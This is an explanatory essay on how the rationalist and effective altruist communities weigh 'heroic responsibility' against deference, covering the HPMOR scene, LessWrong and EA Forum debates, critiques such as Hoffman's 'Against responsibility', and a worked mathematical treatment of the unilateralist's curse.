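# Heroic responsibility and deference norms in the rationalist and effective altruist communities

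## The two ideals and the communities that hold them

Heroic responsibility and deference are two ideals of conduct in the rationalist and effective altruist communities, overlapping movements in which many people work to reduce the risk that advanced artificial intelligence poses to humanity. Heroic responsibility means holding yourself answerable for an outcome until you have secured it, whatever your role and whoever else is in charge. Deference means moving your opinion towards other people's or letting them decide whether you act. Many people who work on AI risk learned both ideals, and for most of a working life the two don't conflict. They do conflict when someone believes that a disaster is coming and the people around them disagree or say nothing.

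### Two communities and how they came to AI

The rationalist community formed in the 2000s around a few blogs about how to think more accurately and act more effectively. Its members study psychology and probability theory to try to correct their own biases, and many of them live in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to a short history on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky were the main contributors to Overcoming Bias, a group blog that opened in November 2006. In March 2009 Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, which became the community's central forum, with his own posts as its first material.

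Yudkowsky had already founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2000. The nonprofit's early research was about making an AI "friendly", and by 2024 its leaders had concluded that further AI development would by default end in human extinction. People who came to LessWrong for advice on reasoning therefore also encountered Yudkowsky's worry about AI. The phrase "heroic responsibility" comes from *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long work of fan fiction that he published between 2010 and 2015. In a 2013 survey, a quarter of LessWrong's users said they had found the site through the book.

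Effective altruists started from charity. They use evidence and reason to work out how to benefit others as much as possible, and try to act on the answer. In *Defining Effective Altruism*, William MacAskill (2019) complained that academics still widely misunderstood the idea, and hoped that a precise definition would keep its meaning from drifting. The early organisations were GiveWell, which evaluates charities, Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income, and 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice. Effective altruists often choose between causes by asking how large a problem is, how much of it extra effort would solve and how few resources already go to it. Some also accept longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Anyone who reasons this way will give great weight to a neglected risk of human extinction. From the late 2000s, the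 charity evaluators and career advisers began to converge with Yudkowsky's institute and the readers of LessWrong.

*Deference Culture in EA* (Joey, 2022) traces effective altruism's strong culture of deference to GiveWell, whose premise is that evaluating charities is hard and that a typical donor does best by relying on a full-time team. Joey frequently met highly involved members who deferred even on which cause to work on and which career to choose, without having looked into either. This is one insider's impression, but it comes from someone who thinks much of the deference makes sense.

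### Heroic responsibility

LessWrong defines heroic responsibility as "the responsibility to get the job done no matter what", which explicitly includes not shifting the responsibility to anyone else. Role responsibility, by contrast, covers only the duties of one's position. Someone with role responsibility who sees a problem has done their job once they report it to whoever is in charge. In the scene that gave the ideal its name, Harry Potter tells a friend that reporting to a teacher does not finish her job.

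A commenter on johnswentworth's LessWrong post *Heroic Responsibility* (2025) gives an office example. An intern in a company's legal department notices a task that every department passes on to the next. It is explicitly not the intern's job, and the chief executive is too busy to deal with it. The intern goes to each department head anyway and says that they need to decide who will take it. If the heads are too proud to hear this from an intern, the intern looks for another way, perhaps letting them think it was their own idea or threatening to go to the chief executive.

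Read literally, the ideal seems to make everyone responsible for every unsolved problem in the world, which another commenter on the post called absurd. Defenders replied that heroic responsibility is voluntary. In their view, you choose a problem and then take on every part of it, including the parts that belong to other departments. One of them added that you must do this without breaking moral rules, but that reading is contested, and the phrase itself includes the words "no matter what".

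The choice of problem matters because a person can bring the same determination to any goal. The pseudonymous Dumbledore's Army, in *Heroic responsibility is morally neutral* (2025), points out that Martin Luther King, the minister of a single church, could have let others lead the civil rights movement, and that Osama bin Laden could have left global jihad to somebody else. Both took heroic responsibility. Whether the goal is right is a separate judgement, and a determined person can get it wrong, which is a reason to consider other people's opinions.

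### Deference in belief and deference in action

The standard argument for deference in these communities comes from Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In one example, a sports team is planning a surprise birthday party for its coach. One player thinks it would be more fun to tell the coach in advance, but the others would rather keep the surprise. The player tells the coach anyway, and so decides the matter for the whole team.

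The player could have deferred to the others in belief or in action. A player who deferred in belief would have concluded that the others were probably right, because they all preferred a surprise. Deferring only in action would have meant keeping quiet because the party belonged to the team, while still thinking the others were wrong. Bostrom and colleagues' slogan for this is "comply in action, defy in thought". Epistemic modesty, the view that you should give your own judgement little more weight than that of equally informed people, is a strong form of deference in belief.

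Deferring in action is worth distinguishing from deferring in belief. A team member who complies but still disagrees can keep arguing, and the team can learn from the argument. If that person instead adopts the majority's opinion and later repeats it as a private conviction, anyone tallying opinions will count one judgement twice. The shift from action to belief is easy to miss at work, where an employee may follow a manager's plan for the sake of coordination and, some months later, believe in it without ever having examined it.

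The birthday party is a unilateralist situation, in which any one member of a group can start or block something that affects everyone. The unilateralist's curse is that well-meaning people who each act on their own estimate will start harmful projects too often, because whoever is most optimistic can go ahead alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse*, a plain-language explanation with examples from AI safety and community building, adds the warning signs: several people could act, none of them needs the others' permission, and they disagree about whether acting is good. Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in a unilateralist situation become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the curse. The EA Forum's entry on the curse lists the usual remedies: a group decision procedure, deliberation before acting, or a norm of deferring to other members' beliefs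 or actions.

Effective altruists have their own reasons to worry about mistakes. 80,000 Hours' *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse* (2018) observes that the organization's advice raises the stakes, because it sends people to important problems, where a setback does more harm, and to neglected ones, where each newcomer has more effect on the field's direction. In a field of fifty people, one clumsy newcomer can change how outsiders see all of them.

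### Who is answerable, and who decides

Arguments about the two ideals often confuse being answerable for an outcome with having the right to decide what happens. Heroic responsibility, on its face, is about being answerable, while the principle of conformity is about who decides. A person can accept both, as the intern does by feeling answerable for the unowned task while the department heads still decide who will do it. A person can also use a right to decide without accepting responsibility for the result, as when a committee member votes a proposal down and never asks what became of the problem.

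One objection to the office example is that quite a few business owners dislike employees who take heroic responsibility for things the owners want to control. Presumably few of these owners would mind an employee lying awake over a missed delivery, but they would mind one rerouting the lorries without asking. Much therefore depends on how one reads Harry's remark that someone else being in charge is no excuse. It could mean only that having a boss is no reason to stop caring whether the thing gets done, or, more strongly, that it is no reason to hold back from doing it yourself. The stronger reading treats being answerable for an outcome as permission to make the decisions.

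These readings hardly differ in practice when consultation takes little effort and the group agrees. Someone who cares about the outcome has good reason to spend an afternoon asking colleagues, since one of them may know of a flaw in the plan. If they approve, the person can go ahead and satisfy both ideals. Skyler Crossman gives similar advice in *Does Somebody Have To, and Will Somebody Else*, a speech to a rationalist gathering, saying that people should ask how they know that the job needs doing and that nobody else will do it before taking responsibility for the world.

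The two ideals conflict when a group rejects an action that one member feels responsible for taking. Bostrom and colleagues imagine scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV while working on a vaccine. Most of the scientists think publishing would be too dangerous, but one believes it would help people build defences and mentions the discovery at a conference. If that scientist feels responsible for the deaths that secrecy might cause, being outvoted does not remove the feeling. But the colleagues may also feel responsible for the deaths that a weapon might cause, and they cannot take the information back.

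Other people's silence is harder to interpret. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium could sustain a chain reaction and produce an explosion of unprecedented power. He assumed, correctly, that scientists elsewhere could make the same discovery, but he could hardly ask them without spreading the information he feared. At first he resolved to tell no one. When war broke out he confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people who cannot consult each other imagine a vote among everyone able to act, and go ahead only if a majority would approve. A believer in heroic responsibility is likely to take the same silence as a sign that nobody else will act.

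Other groups would answer, but too late. When a person falls overboard into cold water, one of Crossman's examples, nobody would call a meeting, including advocates of deference, because sensible people agree that the person should be pulled out. The difficult cases are both urgent and disputed. Someone may expect a dangerous AI system within a year while working for an institution that will take three years to form a view. Advice to wait does not help this person, who also has no assurance that the expectation is right.

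### Expected value and consequentialism

People in both communities tend to argue such cases in terms of expected value, which is the sum of each possible result's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose one person thinks a project has a 10 per cent chance of saving 100 lives and a 5 per cent chance of causing 300 deaths. The expected value is then 10 lives saved minus 15 lost, which is worse than doing nothing. A colleague who puts the chance of harm at 2 per cent gets 10 saved minus 6 lost, and wants to start at once. They disagree by three percentage points about a probability that neither can measure, and both may be sincere.

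Consequentialism is the moral view that the rightness of an act depends on its consequences. It does not by itself favour boldness, since the consequences include the effect on other people's trust and what happens if the actor's estimate is wrong. Naive consequentialism means choosing each act by its estimated results alone, without allowing for one's own error and bias or for the value of being trusted. One safeguard is a side constraint, a rule such as not killing or defrauding that a person keeps even when breaking it seems to lead to better results. MacAskill has endorsed a definition of effective altruism on which its adherents do the most good they can "without violating constraints". A consequentialist can also justify similar rules by their results. In *Considering Considerateness*, Schubert, Garfinkel and Cotton-Barratt argue that being friendly and reliable usually has small direct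 benefits but large indirect ones, through reputation and a more cooperative culture, and that the indirect benefits grow when a person acts as part of a community.

### A short chronology

LessWrong's index page *Heroic Responsibility* lists about forty texts related to the ideal, dated from January 2008 to April 2026. These are some of the main ones, along with writings on restraint and events that tested both ideals.

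- 2008: Yudkowsky publishes "Something to Protect", "Trying to Try" and "Shut up and do the impossible!".
- 2009: Yudkowsky founds LessWrong.
- 2010–2015: *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* appears in instalments.
- 2011: Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours vote on a name for their umbrella organisation and choose the Centre for Effective Altruism.
- 2014: Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg, a nurse, asks on LessWrong whether heroic responsibility suits ordinary people in ordinary jobs.
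- 2016: Bostrom and colleagues publish their paper on the unilateralist's curse.
- 2017: The Centre for Effective Altruism's researchers publish their case for considerateness. On LessWrong, Benquo posts "Against responsibility" and Yudkowsky posts "Hero Licensing".
- 2018: 80,000 Hours publishes its guide to accidental harm.
- 2022: Joey criticises the culture of deference in June. In November the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was a major funder of effective altruism, collapses.
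- 2023: OpenAI's board removes its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returns within days.
- 2025: LessWrong users take up the definition of heroic responsibility again in November.
- 2026: Ihor Kendiukhov posts "My Most Costly Delusion" on LessWrong in March. The year also brings resignations over AI risk and an attack on Altman's home.

### Kinds of evidence

Members of these communities disagree about how well the ideals have served them. In the discussion around the EA Forum post *Taking ethics seriously and enjoying the process*, one participant condemned FTX's conduct but said they missed its ambition and urgency. Another replied that the track record of heroic responsibility "seems quite bad", even leaving FTX aside. Both were giving impressions that can be only partly checked against the available evidence.

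The original texts show what readers were asked to do, which is often milder than the version in circulation, but not what readers went on to do. A mathematical model can be used to prove that a group of well-meaning people will act too often if their errors are independent, but not to show how often real groups meet that condition. Experiments can isolate a single cause, such as the presence of other bystanders, but they mostly study strangers over minutes, while a decision about AI may involve old friends and take years. Surveys record whom people say they trust and what they say they believe, and people do not always act accordingly. Case studies cover real conduct with real stakes, but their cases are a selected sample. Bostrom and colleagues suspect that lone action may look better in history than it was, because its successes were rarer than its failures but more spectacular.

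## What heroic responsibility asks of a person

### The scene in chapter 75

Heroic responsibility enters *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* through an argument about bullying between two schoolchildren, Harry Potter and Hermione Granger. Hermione leads a group of girls at Hogwarts who want to become heroines. In *Chapter 71* they are looking for bullies to fight, and one of them worries that if they find any they will all "get squished like bugs". Bullies do beat up one of the girls, Hannah, and Harry steps in on his own, without telling a teacher.

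Harry and Hermione argue about this in chapter 75, which was out by September 2011 (*Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality discussion thread, part 9*, 2011). Hermione says she would have done "the responsible thing" by telling Professor McGonagall, the deputy headmistress, and letting her handle it. Harry answers that this is what someone playing the role of a responsible girl would do. He then describes another kind of responsibility, in a speech quoted on LessWrong's page *Heroic responsibility*: "whatever happens, no matter what, it's always your fault". By this standard, if Hermione tells McGonagall and the bullying continues, Hermione is still responsible for it. She isn't excused by the school rules, McGonagall's authority or having tried her best. Her job ends when she has protected the other girls permanently.

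Harry and Hermione agree that somebody should protect the victims, but they disagree about when Hermione has done enough. She thinks telling McGonagall completes her duty, while Harry sees it as one step that might not work. Going to a teacher is consistent with his speech. One reader suggested telling McGonagall, watching what happened and going higher if necessary, which would meet Harry's standard. Harry skips that step because he is used to thinking of adults as useless. Some readers accepted his general point but still thought he had handled the bullies badly.

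Yudkowsky returned to heroic responsibility after Hermione's death in HPMOR. In *Chapter 91*, Severus Snape, the potions teacher, visits Harry and offers himself as a warning of where Harry will end up if he takes the blame for her death. Snape then admits that he had put notes under Hermione's pillow telling her where to find the fights. Even the girls' own initiative had depended on an adult whose part in it Harry did not know about, which shows that deciding to be answerable for everything does not make a person aware of everything that is going on.

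### A motive, a way of working and a permission

Readers have taken three different things from the speech, and people who attack one of them often get replies from defenders of another.

Some read heroic responsibility as a motive to keep going until the problem is solved, without asking whose fault it is. This reading has the best evidence of Yudkowsky's approval. In August 2012 he linked to a Reddit discussion of the chapter and praised the replies. Harry's own words are weaker evidence, because readers recalled Yudkowsky warning them not to take everything his characters say as his own view. HPMOR Podcast's *(75) Production Notes* (2012) quotes one of the Reddit replies, in which a user called PlacidPlatypus wrote that responsibility "refers to what you are willing to do about it" and not to anything real about what happened.

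In 2014, Yudkowsky gave an example from his own life. His partner had seasonal affective disorder, a depression that comes back each winter, so she was spending the winter in Chile, and he had ordered 25 LED bulbs from China to build her an artificial sky for her return. He doubted he would have done either without his "strange concept of responsibility", since huge numbers of people have the disorder and he didn't see them doing such things when the usual light boxes failed. Another commenter had more or less cured the same condition by painting the ceiling light blue, on a sleep researcher's suggestion. Determination led Yudkowsky to look beyond the standard remedy, but asking an expert could have the same effect for less money.

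Harry's rule is false as a statement about blame. Suppose ten colleagues notice the same fault, any one of them could fix it, and nobody does. The Shapley value, a standard way of dividing credit or blame, averages the difference each person would have made over every order in which the ten might have acted. Only the first to act makes a difference, and each colleague comes first in a tenth of the orders, so each gets a tenth of the blame. Under Harry's rule, each gets all of it, which makes the total ten times too large. The LessWrong commenter who brought up Shapley values concluded that believing the rule means deceiving yourself, but that acting on it can still be useful because it solves a coordination problem. The fault gets fixed if even one colleague acts as if they were fully responsible for it.

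Others read the speech as describing a way of working, in which you take on whatever other people's roles don't cover. In November 2025 johnswentworth noticed that LessWrong had no post explaining the term to newcomers, and wrote one about a car dealership. The dealership sells a car with a faulty part, and the sales, legal, finance and repair departments pass the complaint around. Since no department is responsible for solving the problem, the owner has to. When an employee, Bob, fails to send out the advertisements, the owner also has to get him to do it. The owner later hires an agency, whose departments pass the problem around in the same way. The owner has no authority there and can only keep pressing people until the advertisements run.

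Several commenters objected that an owner who does all this is just running a business. They wanted cases in which nobody expected anything of the person. One offered Oskar Schindler, a German factory owner who saved about 1,200 Jews during the Second World War. Another offered E. D. Morel, who in 1891 was an ordinary official at a shipping company. Morel noticed that the company's ships carried guns and manacles to the Congo and came back with rubber and other goods. It wasn't his job to look into this, but he worked out that people were using the weapons to take the Congo's resources by force, and he made it his mission to expose and stop the abuses.

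Morel is also a better example than the car dealer because he had no power over the Congo, so he had to find things out and persuade the people who did. The commenter who told his story added that this way of working also suits people who don't want to lead, since employers value a subordinate who does whatever it takes to finish a task without needing more of their attention. Another commenter used the idea to predict who will be competent. A seven-year-old whose mother is an addict and never cooks may cook better than a 25-year-old man who has always had somebody to cook for him.

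The remaining reading, that heroic responsibility permits you to override rules and superiors, has more critics than defenders. Wei Dai, a long-standing LessWrong contributor, thinks the ideal implies that people should ignore norms, such as respecting the decisions of boards and judges, when those norms get in the way of the job. He also partly blames it for the race to build AI. Defenders mostly reply that he has misunderstood the ideal, and some say it already includes moral limits.

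The nearest thing to a defence comes from kuhanj, an effective altruist whose talk became *Taking ethics seriously and enjoying the process*. When a commenter suggested that people who did enormous good had not been reckless, kuhanj cited Schindler and Chiune Sugihara, a Japanese diplomat who issued visas to Jewish refugees. He added two Soviet officers, Stanislav Petrov and Vasily Arkhipov, who acted quickly in nuclear emergencies when it would have been easier to obey orders and go along with the group. Kuhanj combines this with hard constraints and a commitment to non-violence, so he is defending limited disobedience. All four men were also trying to prevent deaths and are now thought to have been right, so his examples leave out officers who defied their superiors and turned out to be wrong.

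### Nurses and sidekicks

Harry is a gifted child in a school run by people he distrusts, while most adults work in organisations that function fairly well. Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg, then a nurse, discussed this difference in an October 2014 LessWrong post that drew more than 200 comments. She quoted the doctor and blogger Scott Alexander on how a hospital treats a patient. A junior doctor sees an odd test result and asks a specialist, who recommends a scan without having met the patient. A technician runs the scan with only a vague idea of the reason. Another specialist names a drug, a pharmacist works out the dose, and a nurse who knows none of this gives the patient the drug. The patient gets better.

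Dixon-Luinenburg predicted that teaching average people heroic responsibility would leave "everyone stepping on everyone else's toes", and that 99 per cent of them would quit within a year. In the comments she described a 600-pound man with heart and kidney failure. Staff would normally have put him on a ventilator around the third day, but for him that would have meant six months in hospital, so the doctor had a good reason to wait. A nurse who saw only the delay, and felt personally responsible for it, could have wrongly pushed for the ventilator.

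She decided not to tell her colleagues about the idea because she expected them to feel insulted or burn out. But she said it had become part of her own values and that she would probably leave nursing because of it.

One commenter thought a hospital full of heroes would also lose the ability to hold anyone to account, because if Alice made a mistake, Bob, Carol and Dan would all be to blame for not stopping her. A defender replied that someone with heroic responsibility is answerable for the whole hospital, including any damage done by interrupting its work. When interrupting would do more harm than the mistake, the defender said, the heroic thing is to "shut up and watch others make horrible mistakes". This answers the objection, but it makes the ideal much less useful to a nurse. To decide whether to speak up, she would have to estimate the effect on the whole hospital, and she is badly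 placed to do that.

Dixon-Luinenburg gave a different answer in *The Importance of Sidekicks*, an essay online by January 2015. At a session of the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on thinking and decision-making, the participants had tried to imagine themselves in 25 years, after saving the world, but she couldn't. A friend suggested that she might be Samwise, the loyal companion of the hero Frodo in *The Lord of the Rings*, and the description fitted. If someone convinced her that their work was valuable and that they were the right person to do it, she would stick by them "whatever it takes". She suspected that the rationalists' focus on heroes was driving people like her away, and she had thought about leaving too.

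Yudkowsky replied that he endorsed this and apologised for any part he had played in making people focus too much on heroes, since "you need a lot of nonheroes per hero". Another commenter thought the right balance depended on how many allies there were. If only one person in the Shire, Frodo's home, cares about destroying the ring, that person needs to be someone like Frodo, who would set out alone. In the commenter's view, a community where more people care is better off with a few effective heroes and plenty of helpers.

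Like Harry, Samwise won't stop until the job is done, but he lets someone else decide how to do it. He defers in action to one person rather than to the group, which is risky if the hero is wrong or takes advantage of him. One reader worried about this kind of exploitation. Dixon-Luinenburg answered that she craved being useful, and that wanting to give too much was already a problem for her with overtime shifts. Sarah Constantin, whom the essay quotes, offered a better safeguard when she pointed out that Sam isn't blindly loyal and stands up to Frodo when Frodo is ruining the mission.

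### Choosing what to be responsible for

In the 2025 discussion, Wei Dai asked what the ideal could mean if it did not make everyone responsible for every unsolved problem. It might mean picking the problem on which an hour of your time has the highest expected value, or where you have the biggest advantage over others. But that is ordinary effective altruist advice, and he couldn't see what was heroic about it. He suggested that the ideal might have been new when there was no such advice.

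The defenders replied that people choose which problems to own. If so, effective altruists' method for choosing a problem applies first, and heroic responsibility begins after the choice. One commenter added that a problem you decline may go unsolved, but you have not failed in a duty.

The scene itself offers some support for this. Hermione had taken up the fight against bullying before Harry lectured her, and he was telling her what being a heroine involves, which matters only to someone who wants to be one. But not everyone who admires the speech treats it as optional. Kuhanj told organisers of university groups that correcting the course of society, which nobody thinks is their job, is part of the assignment for anyone actually doing effective altruism. A listener who accepts that has not chosen a problem in the way the commenters meant. One reader of the talk, worried mainly about burnout,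 wanted to live by the ideal but was less sure about encouraging it among effective altruists and unconvinced that society at large should adopt it.

### Anxiety and emotional blackmail

Telling some people "It's always your fault" is dangerous. A commenter with an anxiety disorder made this point in 2014, estimating that such disorders affect 10 to 18 per cent of adults. One of the hardest things for these people is to stop blaming themselves for events they don't control. Telling them to blame themselves for everything gives them no guidance, because they already do.

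A commenter who also had to manage anxiety replied with the opposite conclusion. For this person, trusting institutions to deal with whatever was reported to them would have been "a recipe for insanity", because they so often fail to. What helped was dropping that trust while also learning that taking on too much responsibility is itself irresponsible. The same commenter pointed out that when other people tell you that you are responsible for something, they are usually making a demand, whereas heroic responsibility is supposed to be a resolution you make yourself, so someone who hears the word in its everyday sense will take the speech as an accusation.

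In 2025 a commenter described what can happen when someone else makes use of a person's sense of heroic responsibility. A friend of his made credible threats of suicide and told him it would be his fault if her life was ruined. He called heroic responsibility "immensely toxic" in that situation. He got out only by saying that he was not ultimately responsible, and staying had not been helping her either. Someone asked whether responsibility still counts as heroic when another person pushes it onto you. The commenter replied by quoting Harry's speech and arguing that if there are no excuses, the friend's pressure isn't an excuse either.

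Another participant answered that responsibility should follow from what you care about, and that there were things he would not do even to save the life of someone threatening him in this way. This is sensible and fits the view that you choose your problems. But Harry says something different, and a frightened person with a guilty conscience is likely to remember Harry's version.

### Advice that leaves out the method

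The anxious commenter of 2014 also argued, in a complaint that applies to everyone, that telling people to "get the job done no matter what" pushes them to work harder without giving them any idea how. A sixth-grader asked to write any poem will probably do worse than one given something to work with. Similarly, in *Zen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance*, a student who can't think of anything to say about the United States writes 5,000 words about the front of one opera house. The phrase also sounds like an instruction to do everything yourself. A defender replied that the speech was meant to make people look for a plan, not to provide one, and to keep them from taking only the fewest steps that would make them seem responsible.

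Their real disagreement was about why people fail to act. The critic's example was a staff member at Penn State University who saw the football coach Jerry Sandusky abusing a child, reported it to his superiors, and did nothing more when nothing significant came of the report. The critic thought any decent person would feel responsible in that position, but that the witness didn't realize the system might fail or know what to do if it did. If most failures happen this way, people need training in how institutions go wrong, and a speech about fault won't help them much. Another commenter thought this diagnosis was false, though neither offered evidence beyond examples.

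Determination can also make people's judgement worse. The participant who told kuhanj that the ideal had a bad track record listed several ways this happens. People take on more than they can manage, or leave a useful job because it won't solve the whole problem. They cut corners that turn out to matter, and undervalue management and maintenance. They justify a bet by giving it a 1 per cent chance of success when the true chance is 0.0001 per cent. A hundred people could solve a problem by each solving 1 per cent of it, but if each tries to solve all of it and manages only 0.01 per cent, 99 per cent is left.

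Kuhanj had never heard of anyone leaving a good role for that reason, and thought that people who take too little responsibility do far more damage, which is harder to see because it consists of things nobody did. The critic then narrowed the claim, saying that the wider world might well need more of this attitude, but that effective altruists already have plenty and should lean towards "the normal way to do things". The numbers in the critic's example are invented, so they illustrate how the mistake would work, not how common it is. But the narrower claim is plausible, because people who seek out a speech about heroic responsibility are probably not the ones who most need to hear it.

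### Bad goals and the wish for control

Determined people also pursue bad aims. *Heroic responsibility is morally neutral* adds that they may work directly against each other, as when one campaigner does everything possible to get houses built and a neighbour does everything possible to block them. Both may be admirably persistent, but much of their effort cancels out.

A LessWrong commenter had raised a more serious version of this in 2012, arguing that destroying things is easier than helping people, so if many people adopt the ideal, a few with destructive values could outweigh the rest. One reply was that nothing can replace individual judgement, since deciding to follow a code is also a judgement. Another, made years later, was that the same argument would count against teaching people to reason well, since criminals can use that skill too, and that bad people won't heed the warning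 anyway. Wei Dai answered that he wasn't trying to warn bad people. He objected to an ideal that makes it respectable to ignore boards, courts and the separation of powers, which already limit the harm that mistaken or malicious people can do.

Benjamin Ross Hoffman, in *Against responsibility* (2017), went further and argued that good intentions lead to much the same result. He was criticizing effective altruists who felt personally responsible for everything that happens. He wrote that people try to control what they take responsibility for, so those who take responsibility for everything try to control everything. Suppose Alice gives to a charity for rare diseases in cute puppies, and Bob gives to one that prevents malaria. Anyone able to direct money to one of them would rather help Bob. If Bob has already accepted that his own money isn't really his while strangers need it more, he has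 no principled reason to respect Alice's claim to hers.

Hoffman thought this explained two kinds of behaviour he saw around him. Some people made power plays and felt entitled to deceive others for the greater good. Others could not weigh every act's consequences for the universe, and were anxious until somebody told them how much was enough. The anxious people wanted to be told what to do, which made them useful to the ambitious ones. Hoffman pointed out that a plan to gain control first and do good afterwards looks the same from outside whatever the planner's aims, so other people have every reason to resist it. He expected such planners never to get as far as doing good, and to affect the world only through the means they used to seek control.

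One commenter defended letting GiveWell tell him what to do. He was willing to give money but not time, and he thought people who study charities full-time would choose better than he would. Another saw no need for a new moral theory, since a consequentialist can weigh the harms of deception and conflict like any other harms.

Hoffman's argument depends on his premise that responsibility leads to control, which is not always true. Morel took responsibility for the Congo without any prospect of running it, and Samwise never wants to be in charge. The premise is more convincing when applied to people who read Harry's speech as permission to overrule others, or who choose a very large problem. Someone who takes responsibility for one patient or one faulty car can leave most of the world to other people, but almost anybody's decisions might affect the survival of humanity.

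## A mathematical argument for restraint

Hoffman worried about people who use responsibility as a reason to take control. Bostrom and colleagues argue for restraint without assuming any such motive. In their model, everyone wants only the common good and has equally good judgement. The group still starts harmful projects too often, because any member can start one alone.

### How the curse arises

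Suppose a project has a true value V, which is positive if the project would do good and negative if it would do harm. Nobody knows V, but each of N people forms an estimate equal to V plus a random error. Each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, and the errors are independent of one another. Each person goes ahead if their own estimate is above zero.

Now take a harmful project. A person holds back as long as their error is too small to lift the estimate above zero, which means an error below −V. If F(x) is the probability that an error is less than x, one person holds back with probability F(−V). Since the errors are independent, all N people hold back with probability F(−V)^N. The project goes ahead unless everyone holds back, so the chance that it happens is

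1 − F(−V)^N

Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so that about two thirds of estimates fall within one unit of the truth, and the project is worth −1. F(1) is about 0.84, so if only one person is able to start the project, they will wrongly do so about 16 per cent of the time. If more people are able to start it, each no more careless than the first, the chance that somebody does is about 50 per cent with four people, 58 per cent with five and 82 per cent with ten.

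Economists call the same effect in auctions the winner's curse. The bidder who most overestimates an object's value tends to win it, and so tends to pay too much. Condorcet's jury theorem describes the opposite effect, in which the average judgement of a large group is usually better than one person's. Adding people improves the average estimate but pushes the highest one further above the truth, and in a unilateralist situation the highest estimate determines whether anyone acts.

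Bostrom and colleagues' clearest historical example is the release of rabbits in Australia. Many people could have released them in the mid-nineteenth century, but hardly anyone had. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two to hunt, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Rabbits became the country's most hated pest.

The strength of the curse depends on how bad the project is relative to the size of people's errors in estimating its value. If five people evaluate a project whose true value is −3, and their errors are still about one unit in size, the chance that at least one of them starts it is less than 1 per cent. Well-meaning people therefore seldom start something that is obviously terrible. But if their errors are also three times as large, the chance returns to 58 per cent. Errors are likely to be large in decisions about unprecedented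 technology, since people have little data and their estimates depend on which theory they favour.

### Raising the bar

People who know about the curse can demand more than a positive estimate before they act. To find out how much more, Bostrom and colleagues assumed that projects are as likely to be good as bad before anyone examines them, with values spread over the same bell curve as the errors. They then looked for the bar that gives the best average result when everyone uses it. For one person the best bar is zero. For two it is 0.54 and for four it is 1, so the need for caution grows quickly even in a small group. These are the results of using a bar of 1:

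| Who can act | Bar for acting | A project worth −1 goes ahead | A project worth +1 goes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 0 | 16% | 84% |
| One person | 1 | 2% | 50% |
| Four people | 0 | 50% | over 99% |
| Four people | 1 | 9% | 94% |

With four people, the higher bar cuts the risk of starting the harmful project from 50 to 9 per cent. It rarely stops them from starting the good one, because at least one of the four will usually have an estimate high enough to clear the bar.

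If a person who uses the same bar is in fact alone, nobody else will take a good project they pass up. They take the good project only 50 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent if they trusted their own estimate. They also avoid harmful projects more often, but if good and harmful projects of this size are equally common, the higher bar raises their overall rate of mistakes from 16 to 26 per cent.

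The model supports heroic responsibility in some cases because the correct bar depends on N, the number of people who have formed a judgement and would act on a favourable one. N can be much smaller than the number of people who could act. Other employees of E. D. Morel's shipping company could presumably have wondered about the guns going to the Congo. If none of them had, their silence was not evidence against exposing the trade, and Morel would have been wrong to discount his own conclusion because of it. People who choose neglected problems, as effective altruists try to, should expect to be in this position fairly often.

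They can also be wrong about it. Someone who thinks nobody else has considered an idea may be one of ten people who considered it last year and quietly dropped it. An idea that nobody has thought of looks the same as one that everybody has rejected. Asking around can distinguish the two, and the effort is usually small compared with the harm from either mistake. The 2013 draft of *The Unilateralist’s Curse* acknowledged in an endnote that real people are uncertain about N, and that including this uncertainty would greatly complicate the model.

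The calculation also assumes that everyone raises the bar. If one careful person uses a bar of 1 while three colleagues still act whenever their estimates are positive, the harmful project happens 42 per cent of the time. Following the principle of conformity alone does some good, but much less than when everyone follows it, so the principle is mainly a proposal about what a community should expect of its members.

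### Sharing reasons, correcting the estimate and yielding

The simplest remedy is for people to share their data and reasoning. They may come to agree, and if they do, the most optimistic person no longer has a different estimate to act on. Bostrom and colleagues put this remedy first but did not think it was enough. Talking takes time, people may not know of each other, and well-informed people often still disagree after a long discussion. Sometimes talking is itself dangerous. The scientists with the airborne HIV, for example, would have to explain their discovery to ask whether they should reveal it.

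Someone who can't consult others can still correct their own estimate. A sensible bidder at an auction values the object as if everyone else has valued it lower, since the bid will win only in that case. Similarly, a person deciding whether to act alone should ask what the project is worth if everyone else has decided against it, because their decision makes a difference only then.

Suppose four scientists each judge correctly 75 per cent of the time whether publishing a paper would be good. Before considering their opinions, the chances that it would be good are even. One of them favours publication. On that opinion alone, publication is 75 per cent likely to be good. But if the others would publish whenever they were in favour, and have not, then three equally reliable people have concluded the opposite. Counting all four opinions, the probability falls to 10 per cent, and the scientist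 should not publish.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post that applies results from the game theory of juries, extends this reasoning. If all four scientists think this way, they will all stay silent whatever they believe, so their silence is no longer evidence of anything. Each can then trust their own opinion again and publish, which makes the others' silence informative again. They can escape this circle if each person acts on a favourable opinion only some of the time. With fifteen people who are each right 75 per cent of the time, and if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, each person in favour should publish with a probability of about 15 per cent.

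Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, proved a general version. If people have the same goals and the same kind of evidence but can't communicate, then once they all follow the best common strategy, none of them can improve the result by departing from it alone, so none of them has a reason to do so.

The best strategy without communication still often fails. When all fifteen people use the 15 per cent rule, a harmful paper comes out about 43 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent if everyone acts on their own opinion, but a useful paper stays unpublished about 18 per cent of the time. A majority vote among the same people would get either paper wrong less than 2 per cent of the time. Even letting one randomly chosen person decide would do better overall, with mistakes 25 per cent of the time.

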